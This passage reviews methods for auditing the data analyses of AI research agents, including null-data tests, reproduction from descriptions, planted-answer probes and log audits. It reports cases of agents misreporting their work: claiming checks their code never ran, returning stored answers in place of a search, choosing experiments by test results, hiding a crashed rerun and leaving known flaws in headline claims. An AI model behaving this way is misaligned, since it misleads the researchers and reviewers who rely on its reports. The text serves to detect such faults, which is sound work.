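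A rule can check that a procedure is present but not that it is appropriate. In the clinic trial, an agent could cluster the standard errors by patient instead of by clinic. With one row per patient, the standard error would stay at about 0.02, but a search for clustering would pass the code. Text searches can also be ambiguous. Stoffl and colleagues searched for "literal" p-values and flagged 15% of analyses in the GPT-5.2 version. They describe the pattern in one place as a p-value that the code did not compute from the data, which would be fabrication, and in another as a hard-coded threshold of 0.05, which is normal practice.

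### Repeating the analysis from its description

Rewriting an agent's code from the agent's description of its method is a stricter test than rerunning the code. *An Analyst-Inspector Framework for Evaluating Reproducibility of LLMs in Data Science* (Zeng, Jin and colleagues, 2025) automates this test with two models. The analyst receives a question and a dataset, and writes code and a description of its method. The inspector receives only the description and basic details such as file names, and writes new code. The analysis counts as reproducible if the two programs give the same result.

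This can catch a description that is incomplete or untrue. If the agent in the clinic trial wrote that it had allowed for clustering but its code had not, the inspector would get a standard error of about 0.037 instead of the agent's 0.02. Once the inspector's results match the agent's, a human reviewer can judge the method from the description without reading all the code.

Zeng and colleagues tested five models, all now old, as analysts on 1,032 tasks from three benchmarks, with GPT-4o as the inspector. A human expert checked a sample of 150 reproducibility verdicts and agreed with 98.7% of them. The table shows how often the analysts' answers matched the benchmark's when their work was reproducible and when it was not. It excludes code that did not run. The analysts were told to think step by step.

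| Analyst | DiscoveryBench: reproducible / not | QRData: reproducible / not | StatQA: reproducible / not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 61% / 27% | 69% / 52% | 81% / 70% |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 42% / 21% | 64% / 57% | 85% / 72% |
| GPT-4o | 39% / 23% | 59% / 49% | 84% / 76% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57% / 31% | 59% / 58% | 90% / 86% |
| o3-mini | 37% / 36% | 58% / 66% | 81% / 79% |

Reproducible work was usually more accurate, but the difference varied widely, and for o3-mini on QRData reproducible work was less accurate. Zeng and colleagues conclude that reproducibility directly improves accuracy, but their regression only weakly supports this. When they told the analyst to redo any work that the inspector could not reproduce, reproducibility rose by 12.2 percentage points, but accuracy rose by only 1.5 points, which was not statistically significant. They report an average accuracy gain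 of 4.15% on the redone tasks, but did not compare this with a second attempt made without the inspector's feedback. Reproducibility and accuracy could also be linked because easy tasks tend to produce work that is both clear and correct.

Reproducible work was also often wrong. With the inspector's feedback, o3-mini reached 72% reproducibility on DiscoveryBench, the hardest of the three benchmarks, but only 37% of those reproducible analyses gave the right answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest reproducibility in most settings but was still one of the most accurate models. Zeng and colleagues warn that the analyst and the inspector can make the same mistake. For example, given the description "compare the 500 patients at programme clinics with the 500 at the others", almost any inspector would get the same z of 2.5.

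### Data with no effect in them

The error in the clinic trial shows up in how often the method finds an effect that doesn't exist. If the programme does nothing, the estimated difference varies around zero with a standard error of 0.037, but the agent divides it by 0.02. Its z-scores are therefore 1.86 times too large, and it will declare a significant result whenever the correct z exceeds 1.96/1.86 in either direction:

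false-positive rate = P(|Z| > 1.96/1.86) = P(|Z| > 1.05) ≈ 0.29

Here Z is a standard normal variable. The agent intended a false positive rate of 5% but gets about 29%, even though its estimate of the difference is correct on every dataset. A tester could detect this by running the agent's method on 20 null datasets, in which the programme has no effect. A sound method would give four or more significant results less than 2% of the time, compared with about 88% for the agent's method.

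If the fault is in a finished script, as it is here, the tester can run the script on thousands of null datasets with little compute. But an agent that chooses its method after looking at the data may choose differently each time, so the tester has to rerun the whole agent on each dataset.

*Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* (2026) reports a test of this kind from November. The researchers removed the treatment effect from simulated experiments and had each of eleven language models analyse 240 of them. The models could try ten rounds of statistical adjustments and saw the estimate and p-value each time. The final confidence interval excluded zero in 9.6% to 12.5% of experiments, depending on the model, although the intended rate was 5%. When a model had to fix each round's adjustment before seeing that round's batch of data, the rate fell to between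 5.4% and 7.9%. It rose again, to between 8.8% and 12.1%, when the researchers applied the same adjustments to the complete data and reported the most significant one, so the adjustments themselves did not cause the excess.

### Eleven questions with real and shuffled data

In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) used null data to check an agent's conclusions on 11 of the 12 BLADE datasets. They made the null version of each dataset by shuffling every column independently, which keeps the values in each column but destroys any relationship between columns. GPT-5.2-Codex then answered the research question on a scale from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes).

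The agent analysed each real dataset 100 times and each shuffled one 100 times. In each set of 100 runs, the researchers tested five changes that should not affect a competent analyst, using 20 runs for each. They added irrelevant columns, replaced the column names with generic labels, swapped the column names, began the question by stating a strong belief that the answer was yes, or began it by stating a strong belief that the answer was no.

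They applied two tests to the answers. The Yes check asks whether the agent's average answer on the real data is reliably above 50. It draws 10,000 random resamples from the 100 answers and passes if fewer than 5% of them have an average of 50 or less. The Overlap check compares the distribution of answers on real data with the distribution on shuffled data:

overlap = ∫ min(f_real(x), f_null(x)) dx

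The two functions are smoothed versions of the distributions. The overlap is 0 if they are completely separate and 1 if they are identical, and a dataset passes if the overlap is below 0.2. An agent that said yes to everything would pass the Yes check but fail this one.

| Question | Average, shuffled data | Average, real data | Overlap | Checks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructors' beauty and student ratings | 7.2 | 69.9 | 0.000 | Both |
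| Tooth loss in humans and other primates | 26.5 | 93.9 | 0.019 | Both |
| Skin tone and red cards in football | 23.2 | 64.3 | 0.052 | Both |
| Nut-cracking by chimpanzees | 30.4 | 70.0 | 0.069 | Both |
| Gender and mortgage approval | 29.8 | 53.5 | 0.102 | Both |
| Student–teacher ratio and school performance | 17.3 | 55.8 | 0.280 | Yes check only |
| Contests between groups of capuchin monkeys | 24.5 | 29.9 | 0.540 | Neither |
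| Feminine hurricane names and precautions | 21.1 | 27.6 | 0.549 | Neither |
| A simplified page layout and reading speed in dyslexia | 24.6 | 21.4 | 0.681 | Neither |
| Having children and extramarital affairs | 30.5 | 20.5 | 0.746 | Neither |
| Children's use of social information across cultures | 31.9 | 34.5 | 0.842 | Neither |

For all 11 questions, at least one run on the real data gave an answer above 50, so a user who ran the agent once could have gotten a yes to any of them. In the five cases where the agent failed both checks, its average answer was no, which may well be correct, so failing both checks does not mean that the agent did badly.

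The schools question is harder to interpret. Rewolinski and colleagues conclude that the agent's yes may not be grounded in the data. But its average answer was 17.3 on shuffled data and 55.8 on real data, so it was clearly responding to something real. The overlap is high mainly because its answers on the real data varied so much (standard deviation 19.9). The result is better evidence of an unstable conclusion than of a tendency to find effects in noise, and it would have passed with a cutoff of 0.3.

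The agent sometimes found effects in noise. Rewolinski and colleagues read its explanations for strong yes answers on shuffled data and traced the vast majority to two faults. The first was misreading p-values. On the affairs question, the agent got p-values of 0.78 and 0.87, said the data supported the claim, and answered 80. The second was running several tests and basing its answer on the one with the lowest p-value. On the question about children's use of social information, it found no effect of age on either of two outcomes (p-values of about 0.50 and 0.76), but one of several comparisons between sites had a p-value of about 0.006, and it answered 70.

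On the chimpanzee question, the agent tested age, sex and help from another chimpanzee, found that only sex was significant, and answered 60. With three independent tests on data with no signal, at least one p-value will fall below 0.05 about 14% of the time. The wording of the question may have contributed, because it covered all three factors together and gave no instructions for what to answer if only one mattered.

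A model's estimate of how stable a conclusion is does not replace these runs. A second GPT-5.2-Codex agent read each analysis and estimated how many of 100 similar analyses would give a higher answer. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.34 with the actual proportions on real data and 0.18 on shuffled data.

Eight of the 11 classifications settled within five to ten runs on the real data. The red-card question took about 15. The schools question still got a different classification more than half the time until the sample reached about 50 runs, and the mortgage question needed about 100. The close cases, where a check would be most useful, therefore need the most runs.

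### Choosing the right null

A null test can only reveal faults that affect the results on the null data. In the clinic trial, shuffling every column would scatter the patients' outcomes across clinics, so patients at the same clinic would no longer be more alike than patients at different clinics. The agent's method would then have the correct false-positive rate of 5% and would pass. To expose the error, a tester has to keep each clinic's patients together and choose at random which ten clinics to label as having the programme. The false-positive rate would then be about 29%.

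Column shuffling misses confounding for a similar reason. If sicker patients are more likely to take a drug, a simple comparison may show a stable but misleading difference in the real data and no difference after shuffling. An agent that made this comparison would pass both checks that Rewolinski and colleagues used.

The null also has to match the size of effect that matters. A school deciding whether to hire more teachers needs to know whether smaller classes help enough to justify the cost, and a null with no relationship can't test that. Rewolinski and colleagues therefore repeated their analysis with a null in which the explanatory variables accounted for 1% of the variation in the outcome. The red-card and mortgage questions no longer passed both checks, because the agent tended to answer yes on the null data too.

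Human researchers also disagree about what a null test proves. *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models* (2026) challenges a published finding that scientists produce more papers after they start using language models. The original analysis dated each scientist's adoption from the first paper that a detector flagged as written with a model. The critics saw a similar rise in output when they replaced the detector with random flags, and again when they replaced it with a search for ordinary words such as "data" and "find". This is probably because a scientist's first flag tends to come during a productive period, whatever the flag detects.

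*A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity* (2026) replies that these placebos were contaminated. Prolific authors are more likely to receive any flag, so the placebo groups contained about 1.3 to 1.5 times as many real adopters as they would by chance. If adoption raises output, the placebo groups would show some of that rise too. This weakens the random and keyword tests but does not affect the critics' test that applied the original detector to the period from January 2020 to June 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and also found a rise.

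### Swapping the information an agent receives

An agent can also reach a correct answer by finding it somewhere, like the agent in the study by Fei and colleagues that took an exact formula from the documentation. Luo and Peng (2026), in *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory*, test for this by giving an agent the same question under three conditions:

- CLEAN: the agent has only the information that the benchmark intends it to have.
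- GOLD: the tester adds a source that states the correct answer.
- SHAM: the tester adds the same source with a wrong answer of the same type and about the same length.

If the agent does better under GOLD than under CLEAN, the extra source helped, but the improvement might come from having any extra source at all. Comparing GOLD with SHAM rules out that explanation, because the two differ only in whether the stated answer is correct. In one example, the agent was asked who wrote the screenplay for Alain Resnais's second film. It was wrong under CLEAN, gave the correct name under GOLD, and repeated the false name under SHAM.

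| Model | CLEAN | GOLD | SHAM | GOLD minus SHAM (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.0% | 70.9% | 45.0% | 25.9 points (19.6 to 32.4) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 67.0% | 83.9% | 60.0% | 23.9 points (18.0 to 30.2) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 72.0% | 83.3% | 64.3% | 19.1 points (13.5 to 24.8) |

Part of each gap comes from the wrong answer lowering scores, since every model scored seven or eight points lower under SHAM than under CLEAN. Access to the correct answer also hid a difference between models. Qwen2.5-32B beat Qwen2.5-14B by 5.0 points under CLEAN but scored 0.6 points lower under GOLD, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

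Luo and Peng also tried to detect copying from the transcript alone, with a program that looked for a single source containing most of the words in both the question and the agent's answer. They measured the probability that the program would score a run that relied on the planted answer higher than an honest success, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The probability was between 0.93 and 0.97 when one source gave the whole answer, but fell to 0.38 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.14 for Qwen2.5-32B when they split the answer across two sources. The experiment still worked on the split answers, with gaps between GOLD and SHAM of 11.8 and 14.6 points.

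These were small open models answering trivia questions from Wikipedia passages, so the size of the gap is weak evidence of how often current agents copy results in data analysis. But the same design would work there. A tester could add a note to the clinic data giving 0.05 as the difference found in an earlier analysis, then change the figure to 0.08 in another run. The patient data would be the same in both runs, so an agent that reported 0.08 in the second would probably have copied it. An agent could pass this test and still have ignored clustering.

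### Trying to refute the claim

All of these checks examine an analysis that the agent has already chosen to run. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, points out that releasing the code and results does not show that the study could have refuted its hypothesis. For example, an agent may change a method, a dataset and a setting at once and then credit the method for any improvement. Someone else can reproduce that result exactly and still not know what caused it. The survey found almost no independent checks for confounding in studies designed by agents.

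Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, argue that agents should spend their effort trying to refute their own claims. They reason that each test an agent runs on a program can eliminate faulty versions, whereas reanalysing a fixed dataset produces no new measurements, so further attempts mostly add plausible explanations. They conclude that an agent's claim in an empirical science should count as a hypothesis until an experiment confirms it.

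In a demonstration of the problem, two agents analyzed the same US health survey from 2017–2018. One was told to find evidence that people with more vitamin D have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other to find no correlation. Both had to make defensible choices. The first reported that symptom scores were 0.045 points lower for every 10 nmol/L of vitamin D (95% interval 0.023 to 0.068 lower, p = 0.0006). The second reported that they were 0.005 points higher for every 10 nmol/L (interval 0.050 lower to 0.060 higher, p = 0.855).

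The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the units differ. Per 10 nmol/L, the second agent's interval runs from −0.050 to +0.060, which includes the first agent's estimate of −0.045. The second analysis was less precise and doesn't rule out the effect the first one found. The agents still wrote opposite conclusions, each in line with its instructions.

Fa and Culjak propose that every claim from observational data should come with the best attempt to refute it. The agent would suggest other explanations, such as confounding or measurement error, and run checks in which the result should disappear if one of those explanations is true. Journals could ask for a runnable version of the analysis and encourage reviewers to use an agent to examine it. Researchers have often skipped such work because it takes time, but if an agent can produce an analysis with almost no effort, it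 can also produce attempts to refute it.

A system called POPPER already does some of this. It designs a sequence of tests that could each count against a hypothesis and combines their results using e-values. An e-value is a measure of evidence that is never negative and averages at most 1 if there is no effect. If this holds for each new test given the results so far, the product of the e-values has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 when there is no effect. The system can therefore stop after any test without raising its false-positive rate above 5%.

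That guarantee depends on each test being valid. If POPPER used the agent's standard error in the clinic trial, its p-values would be too small, so the e-values calculated from them would be too large. POPPER also works only with existing databases. Fa and Culjak cite a case where a significant association between a genetic variant and a gene's activity could lead it to infer a regulatory role that does not exist, and they want agents to design new experiments as well.

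Experiments are not always possible, and they don't remove the need for a valid analysis. The clinic trial was a randomized experiment, and the agent still drew the wrong conclusion from it. An agent that overlooks clustering when it analyses the trial may also overlook it when it tries to refute the result, so it helps if someone else chooses at least some of the tests.

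## Audits of what agents did on the way to an answer

An auditor reads the transcript, code, data files and discarded results from an agent's whole run, and can find faults that the final analysis doesn't contain, such as a dataset the agent replaced or several failed attempts behind one reported success. Running the agent's method on null data, or rewriting its code from a description, tests only the analysis the agent finally chose.

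### Four shortcuts in machine learning research

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) audits two AI scientist systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. Both take a research task in machine learning and produce a finished paper without human help. The researchers used each system's default language models, except in The AI Scientist v2, where they replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet with OpenAI's o3-mini for writing code. These models are now old, so the results are better evidence about how to audit agents than about how current agents behave.

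The researchers invented a task so that no model could have memorized the answers. Each item is a row of symbols, each with one of four shapes and one of four colours. A row is accepted if it satisfies a hidden rule, such as having exactly three triangles and a red symbol in fourth place. The systems had to develop a program that learns the rule from labelled examples. Because the researchers controlled the rule, the difficulty and the labels, they could change one thing at a time.

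The first test was about choosing benchmarks. Each system had to pick four of 20 datasets, which were listed in random order under random names. The list also gave the best previous accuracy on each dataset, which was higher for easier ones. Agent Laboratory picked the first four on the list in 82% of the runs in which it picked any. The AI Scientist v2 favoured easy datasets, with 47% of its picks from the easiest of five tiers. That share fell to 18% when the researchers removed the previous accuracies.

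To test for data leakage, the researchers flipped 20% or 30% of the labels at random. No method can predict random flips without seeing the test labels, so accuracy on the flipped test set should not be much above 80% or 70%. A higher score would suggest that the system had used those labels. In 20 runs of each system, the researchers found no peeking at the test data, but Agent Laboratory exceeded the limit once and The AI Scientist v2 did so five times, including three scores of 100%. When the researchers read the code, they found that the systems had tested their methods on part of the data, or on new data the systems had generated, and did not always disclose this in their papers. A suspicious score was therefore a good reason to read the code, but an ordinary score did not show that the data were right, since Agent Laboratory also used generated data in a run that scored only 66%, below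 the limit of 70%.

The third test offered two equally reasonable measures of accuracy, one giving more weight to rows with many shapes and the other to rows with many colours. The researchers corrupted the test labels so that one measure gave a worse score. A system choosing measures to improve its reported results would report only the better one. When the instructions listed the shape measure first, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure in all 20 runs, including the ten where it gave the worse score. When they listed the colour measure first, it reported both in 17 of 20. The AI Scientist v2 used neither measure in 16 of 40 runs and substituted others, such as training loss. These choices were arbitrary but did not favour the systems' own results, and the researchers found no evidence of deliberate misuse.

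The last test was for selective reporting, which means trying several analyses and reporting one because of its result. Both systems run many experiments and score them internally to decide which to take further. Luo and colleagues took five experiments from each of 20 projects, chosen so that the training, validation and test results all ranked them in the same order. They then reversed the test results, so that the experiment with the best training and validation results had the worst test result. A sound procedure ignores test results when it chooses between experiments, so the reversal should not have changed which experiments the systems chose.

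| Experiment chosen | Agent Laboratory: original / reversed | The AI Scientist v2: original / reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Best on training and validation data | 78.5% / 43.5% | 82.0% / 31.5% |
| Worst on training and validation data | 1.0% / 10.0% | 0.0% / 49.0% |

Each percentage comes from 200 choices. The choices are not fully independent, because each project appears ten times, but the shifts are much too large to be noise. They result from a design fault that gives the scoring step access to the test results.

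This kind of selection makes a method look better than it is. Suppose five methods each have a true accuracy of 70%, and a system scores them on 1,000 test items. The standard error of each score is about 1.45 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the best of the five scores will average 71.7%. With 100 methods, it will average 73.6%. Readers can't detect this inflation if a paper reports only the best score.

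### The paper alone, or the logs and code as well

Luo and colleagues also measured how much logs and code help a grader. For each of the four faults, they assembled 200 projects, half of which had the fault, and wrote a prompt explaining what to look for. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the projects first from the paper alone, then from the paper, logs and code.

| Fault | Accuracy from the paper alone | Accuracy with logs and code |
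|---|---|---|
| Poor choice of benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misuse of metrics | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Selection after seeing test results | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% |

Random guessing would score 50%, so the paper alone was almost useless. The gain was largest for leakage, which a few lines of code can confirm or rule out. But neither system had leaked data on its own, so the researchers added the fault by putting the test set into the training set and editing the logs to match. They also added cases of metric misuse. Faults that arise naturally may be harder to find.

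Even with the logs and code, the grader rejected 30% of the sound projects and missed 22% of the faulty ones. If only 10 projects in 100 had a particular fault, the grader would flag about 35, of which 8 would be faulty and 27 sound. At this level of accuracy, a flag is a reason to look more closely. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require the logs and code of any research done by an AI system.

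Access to files also seems to have helped in Fei and colleagues' study of 100 research tasks. On the 50 runs that experts also labelled, the study's agentic judge found 81% of the faults the experts found, and its kappa with them was 0.75. A simpler judge, which ran on the same model (Claude Opus 5) but read only the transcript in a single pass, found 64% and had a kappa of 0.53. The agentic judge's detailed rubric, which the simpler judge did not have, may explain some of the difference.

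### Right results with wrong explanations

One run in the same study shows how an agent can reproduce a published result without confirming it. The task was to classify noisy electrical-style pulses, and in the published work one step had raised accuracy by 28.8 percentage points. The agent, which ran on MiniMax M3, generated its own pulses from this formula:

V(t) = A(e^(−t/τ₂) − e^(−t/τ₁))

Here V(t) is the height of the pulse at time t, A sets its size, and τ₁ and τ₂ set how quickly it rises and falls. The agent gave each class of pulse its own ranges for A, τ₁ and τ₂ and added noise. It then fitted the same formula to each noisy pulse and gave the classifier the fitted curve. Accuracy rose from 40% to 68.8%, exactly the published gain, and the agent treated the match as confirmation.

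Suppose τ₂ is between 10 and 15 microseconds for one class and between 20 and 25 for another, so its value determines the class. Fitting the formula recovers τ₂ from the noisy data, and a classifier then needs only a cutoff near 17 to separate the two classes. Fei and colleagues classify this as a hidden data leak because the classifier receives the values that define the labels from the fit.

This experiment was bound to favour curve fitting, because the agent had generated the data from the same formula it later fitted. Curve fitting can be a legitimate way to remove noise, but real pulses may not follow the formula, and their classes may differ in ways it does not capture. A grader that compared the agent's gain with the published one would pass the work. To find the fault, a grader has to notice that the data-generating code and the curve-fitting code use the same formula.

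Eulig (2026), in *Position*, describes a related pattern called "Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism", in which an agent reports a correct result but gives an explanation that its own data contradict. Agents worked with a simulated light detector embedded in ice and had to find out whether photon arrival times could distinguish muons from electrons. One measure that works is the share of photons that arrive within a nanosecond of the first, which is higher for muons.

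Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 received no hints, and three of them calculated a slightly different quantity, the share of photons that arrived in the first 20–25% of each event's own time range. At a distance of 10 metres, this share averaged 0.92 for electrons and 0.69 for muons, which clearly separated the two. The agents concluded that electrons produce a sharper initial burst of light, but the sharper burst comes from muons. In the same events, the share that arrived within a nanosecond was 0.17 for electrons and 0.37 for muons.

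The agents' measure was reflecting the number of photons. Electron events had about eight times as many, so they were more likely to include a few very late ones. These late photons stretched the time range, so most of the others fell in its first quarter. At 25 metres, where the two particles produced similar numbers of photons, the measure was 0.51 for both. Someone who believed the agents' explanation would not have expected the measure to stop working.

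Eulig found the pattern in 7 of 28 runs:

| Model | Runs with the pattern |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 of 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 of 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 of 4 |

There are too few runs to compare the models or to estimate how common the pattern is. The 95% interval for 4 in 20 is 6% to 44%, and the total also depends on the mix of prompts. With Opus, the pattern appeared in three of the five runs without hints, one of the five that received misleading background, and none of the ten that either followed a set procedure or received the correct measure. With Gemini, it appeared in both runs that used the set procedure.

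Eulig claims only that the pattern exists, and a few well-documented cases are enough to show that. The coding still required judgement, and only one person did it. For example, the three agents without hints gave other measures more prominence in their reports, so a different coder might not have counted a wrong explanation of a secondary measure. Others can check the cases because the simulation data are public.

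The misleading background included a false statement that electrons have the higher share of early photons. All five Opus agents tested this against their data and rejected it. One of them then chose a different measure, the spread of arrival times, and justified it by stating that muon photons spread over 10 to 15 nanoseconds, although its own results gave 6.7. An agent can therefore pass a test of correcting a false claim and still make another one in the same report.

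Eulig proposes turning the explanation into a prediction about conditions the agent did not use to support it, then testing that prediction. This caught four of the seven cases, and recalculating the known measure caught the other three. Eulig designed both checks after coding the cases, so they may do less well on new ones. A wrong explanation can also pass the prediction test if its predictions happen to be correct at every setting tested.

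### Expert review of a clinical analysis

In *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* (Keane, 2026), experts followed an analysis through five stages: proposing questions, writing a plan, preparing the data, running the statistics and reporting the findings. Claude Sonnet 4.6 analyzed data from a published study of 7,802 eyes treated for macular degeneration, a disease of the retina. In nine runs it only proposed questions, in nine it wrote a plan from the study's aims and carried it out, and in nine it received a detailed plan. A researcher with six years' experience of clinical data analysis checked the work, and the analyst from the original study confirmed the findings.

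All nine plans that Claude wrote used an appropriate statistical framework. Most of the serious errors came later:

| Stage | Error | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Wrote that the number of injections "may be used" in the model | Left the choice of model open |
| Selecting eyes | Used a strict inequality that excluded eyes exactly on the boundary | Lost 184 of 5,978 eyes |
| Fitting the model | Included the number of injections, which the plan excluded | Biased some of the estimates |
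| Preparing follow-up data | Split the records into 83,088 rows instead of 35,949 | Overstated how well the model predicted outcomes |
| Describing results | Reported a crashed script's corrected rerun without mentioning the crash | Hid a change in the analysis |
| Interpreting results | Explained a reversed effect as a paradox | Gave a wrong clinical conclusion |

These errors were often not visible in the main results. Seven of the nine runs that wrote their own plan lost the 184 eyes, yet the median time to reach good vision was between 2.03 and 2.04 years in every completed run. Repeating the analysis did not help either, because two of the three ways of using Claude made the same boundary error in all three of their runs, so a majority vote would have confirmed it.

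A good plan did not guarantee good code. Claude's detailed plan included an instruction to leave the number of injections out of the model, with the reason for it, but all eight runs that finished used that variable anyway. The key estimate was a hazard ratio, which here compares how quickly eyes reached good vision when their starting vision differed by five letters on an eye chart. The original study's figure was 1.434. Four of the eight runs got between 1.22 and 1.26, and the other four were within 0.01 of the original. A grader that checked only this number would have passed those last four, even though they did not follow the instruction either.

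The review was also too strict about units. Several runs reported the hazard ratio per letter (1.075) instead of per five letters, and Keane counts this as a lack of clinical judgement. Hazard ratios multiply, so the ratio for five letters is 1.075⁵ ≈ 1.436, almost exactly the original result. Clinicians may find the per-letter unit inconvenient, but it does not make the method invalid.

The original analysis did not allow for the similarity between two eyes of the same patient, which is the mistake the agent made in the clinic trial, and several variables violated an assumption of the statistical model. Claude's analyses had the same faults, so comparing them with the original would not have revealed the errors. When Keane later told the agents to run diagnostic checks, they did so in 17 of 18 runs. This pilot study covered one model and one dataset, so it can show where errors occur, but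 not how often they occur in clinical analysis generally.

### Coding the reasoning in thousands of runs

In a much larger study, *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran agents more than 25,000 times on tasks from eight scientific domains, including simulating molecules and identifying unknown ions in a solution. The agents used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model GPT-OSS-120B.

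Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled steps in the transcripts as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgements, updates or commitments, and linked the steps that depended on each other. The researchers then searched these graphs for patterns. In 68% of the transcripts, an agent gathered evidence but did not use it. In 53%, it stated a hypothesis that it never tested. Agents revised a belief because of contrary evidence in 26%, and tested one hypothesis in several independent ways in 7%.

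These numbers are not rates of invalid work. An agent whose first hypothesis is correct may have nothing to revise, so the 26% is not the share of agents that responded properly when the evidence went against them. Calculating that share would require counting only the transcripts in which contrary evidence appeared. Agents also ignored evidence most often (82%) in tasks with a well-defined procedure, where the best agents did well, and least often (60%) in tasks that required forming hypotheses, which agents found much harder. Some of the ignored evidence therefore probably did not matter to the result.

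A large sample doesn't remove errors in the coding. If the coder detects a share d of the real cases and wrongly flags a share f of the other transcripts, then

observed rate = d × true rate + f × (1 − true rate)

An observed rate of 68% could mean a true rate of 51%, if the coder detects 95% of real cases and wrongly flags 40% of the others, or 83%, if it detects 80% and wrongly flags 10%. Running more agents would not show which is closer. The coder, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was also one of the models studied, so it may have coded its own transcripts differently from the others. Comparisons between domains are more reliable than the rates themselves, provided the coder makes similar errors in each domain.

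Another problem with the rates that Fei and colleagues report is that their agentic judge normally had to list at least 28 issues for each run. If it listed fewer, a program rejected its report and the judge had to find more. A separate step then matched the issues to a list of 45 kinds of fault, and the average run had 16 of them. The quota may well have raised this number. The judge's agreement with experts is some reassurance, although the experts used the same rubric.

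Fei and colleagues report that in 82.5% of runs the agent identified a serious flaw in its own work and left it uncorrected. That figure is uncertain because it depends on the coder's error rate, but readers can check individual cases themselves. In one run, an agent compared a simple model for forecasting a building's energy use with a neural network and reported that the simple model's error was 22.4% lower. The agent then wrote in its own review that the neural network was "almost certainly broken" and that the finding was uninterpretable, but the abstract still opened with the 22.4% figure.

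### Violations that do no harm

An audit can also report too many violations. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) describes AgentPex, a tool that extracts rules from an agent's instructions and uses GPT-5 mini to check transcripts against them. The researchers tried it on 424 customer service conversations. Among 58 runs in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet got a perfect score for the outcome, AgentPex found at least one violation in 48, or 83%.

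Many of these violations were trivial. The most common was messaging the customer and calling a tool in the same turn, which accounted for 449 of the 723 violations in all the Claude runs. In one run, the agent correctly cancelled two duplicate flights. AgentPex marked the agent down for telling the customer that the new itinerary "makes more sense", because the rules forbade subjective comments. It also marked the agent down for not checking that the cancellations had gone through, which would have mattered if one had failed.

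Other violations were serious even when nothing went wrong. In seven instances, an agent running on o4-mini changed an account without verifying the customer's identity. In the 83% figure, a breach like this counts the same as an unnecessary remark, so the figure is not an estimate of how often agents succeed by unacceptable means. AgentPex's overall scores weight some rules more heavily than others, but they can count one fault twice if it breaks two overlapping rules.

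Sharma and colleagues checked 13 of the flagged violations by hand and found that all of them were real. With so small a sample, the share of false flags could still be as high as 21%. More importantly, a correct flag can have no bearing on the result, so the grader of a data analysis also has to check whether the violation could change the conclusion. An agent that analysed the clinic trial might break one rule about naming variables and another about allowing for clustering, but only the second violation affects whether the programme appears to work.

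### What a grader needs to see

Much of an agent's transcript is its own account of what it is doing, and that account may not match what drove its decisions. Eulig cites earlier research that found such mismatches in language models' explanations, but Eulig's study did not test whether the agents' stated reasons were their real ones. The same doubt applies to any study that classifies agents' reasoning from their transcripts.

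Executed code is stronger evidence, because it determines the result whatever the agent writes about it. In Keane's study, the model formula showed whether an analysis had included the number of injections. Fei and colleagues found that the code differed from the described method in 72% of runs. For example, an agent running on DeepSeek V4 Pro reported that it had checked its findings against a catalogue of 44 items from historical texts. Its code contained no such catalogue, but a model judge that did not compare the report with the code gave it full marks.

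An audit also has to check that the code it reviews is the code that ran. In a task on quantum error correction, an agent submitted a program that contained a real search for the best solution but by default skipped it and returned a stored answer. Someone who read only the search function would have thought the method was sound.

Code cannot show why an agent made a choice. If an agent drops two clinics from the smoking trial, the code will be the same whether it did so because their records were incomplete or because their results were disappointing. The order of events helps here. An exclusion that the agent planned before it saw any outcomes is less suspicious than one it made just after getting a p-value of 0.18. A grader therefore needs several kinds of record:

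| Record | What a grader can find | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and analysis plan | Departures from the intended method | Including the number of injections |
| Original data and the data analysed | Missing, replaced or invented data | The 184 missing eyes |
| Code and a log of what ran | Methods that differ from the description | The search that never ran |
| Results of every attempt, in order | Selective reporting | Choosing an experiment by its test result |
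| Final report | Claims that the results do not support | The comparison with a broken neural network |

Some logs in the study by Fei and colleagues exceeded four million characters, so the researchers gave the judge a tool for searching them and reconstructing earlier versions of files. Logs can also be incomplete, and Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their audit may miss misconduct that leaves no trace in them. It is therefore safer to have the software that runs the agent record every command and result than to rely on the agent's own summary, which may leave out a crash and a rerun.

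## Many agents on one dataset, and selection among valid analyses

An agent that reports one analysis may have run nineteen others and left them out. This is hard to detect from the reported analysis alone, because all 20 may be valid and the fault lies in how the agent chose which one to report. Suppose the smoking programme has no effect, and an agent analyses the clinic trial in 20 ways. All 20 allow for clustering, but they differ in which patients they exclude, how they define stopping smoking and which characteristics they adjust for. Each has a 5% chance of giving a significant result. If the results were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Analyses of the same patients overlap, so the true chance would be lower, but still above 5%.

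### Sound analyses that disagree

Human experts often reach different conclusions from the same data. Silberzahn and colleagues (2018) asked 29 teams whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found a statistically significant bias and nine did not. Their odds ratios, where 1 means no difference, ranged from 0.89 to 2.93. Studies like this take months or years to organise, so researchers rarely run them.

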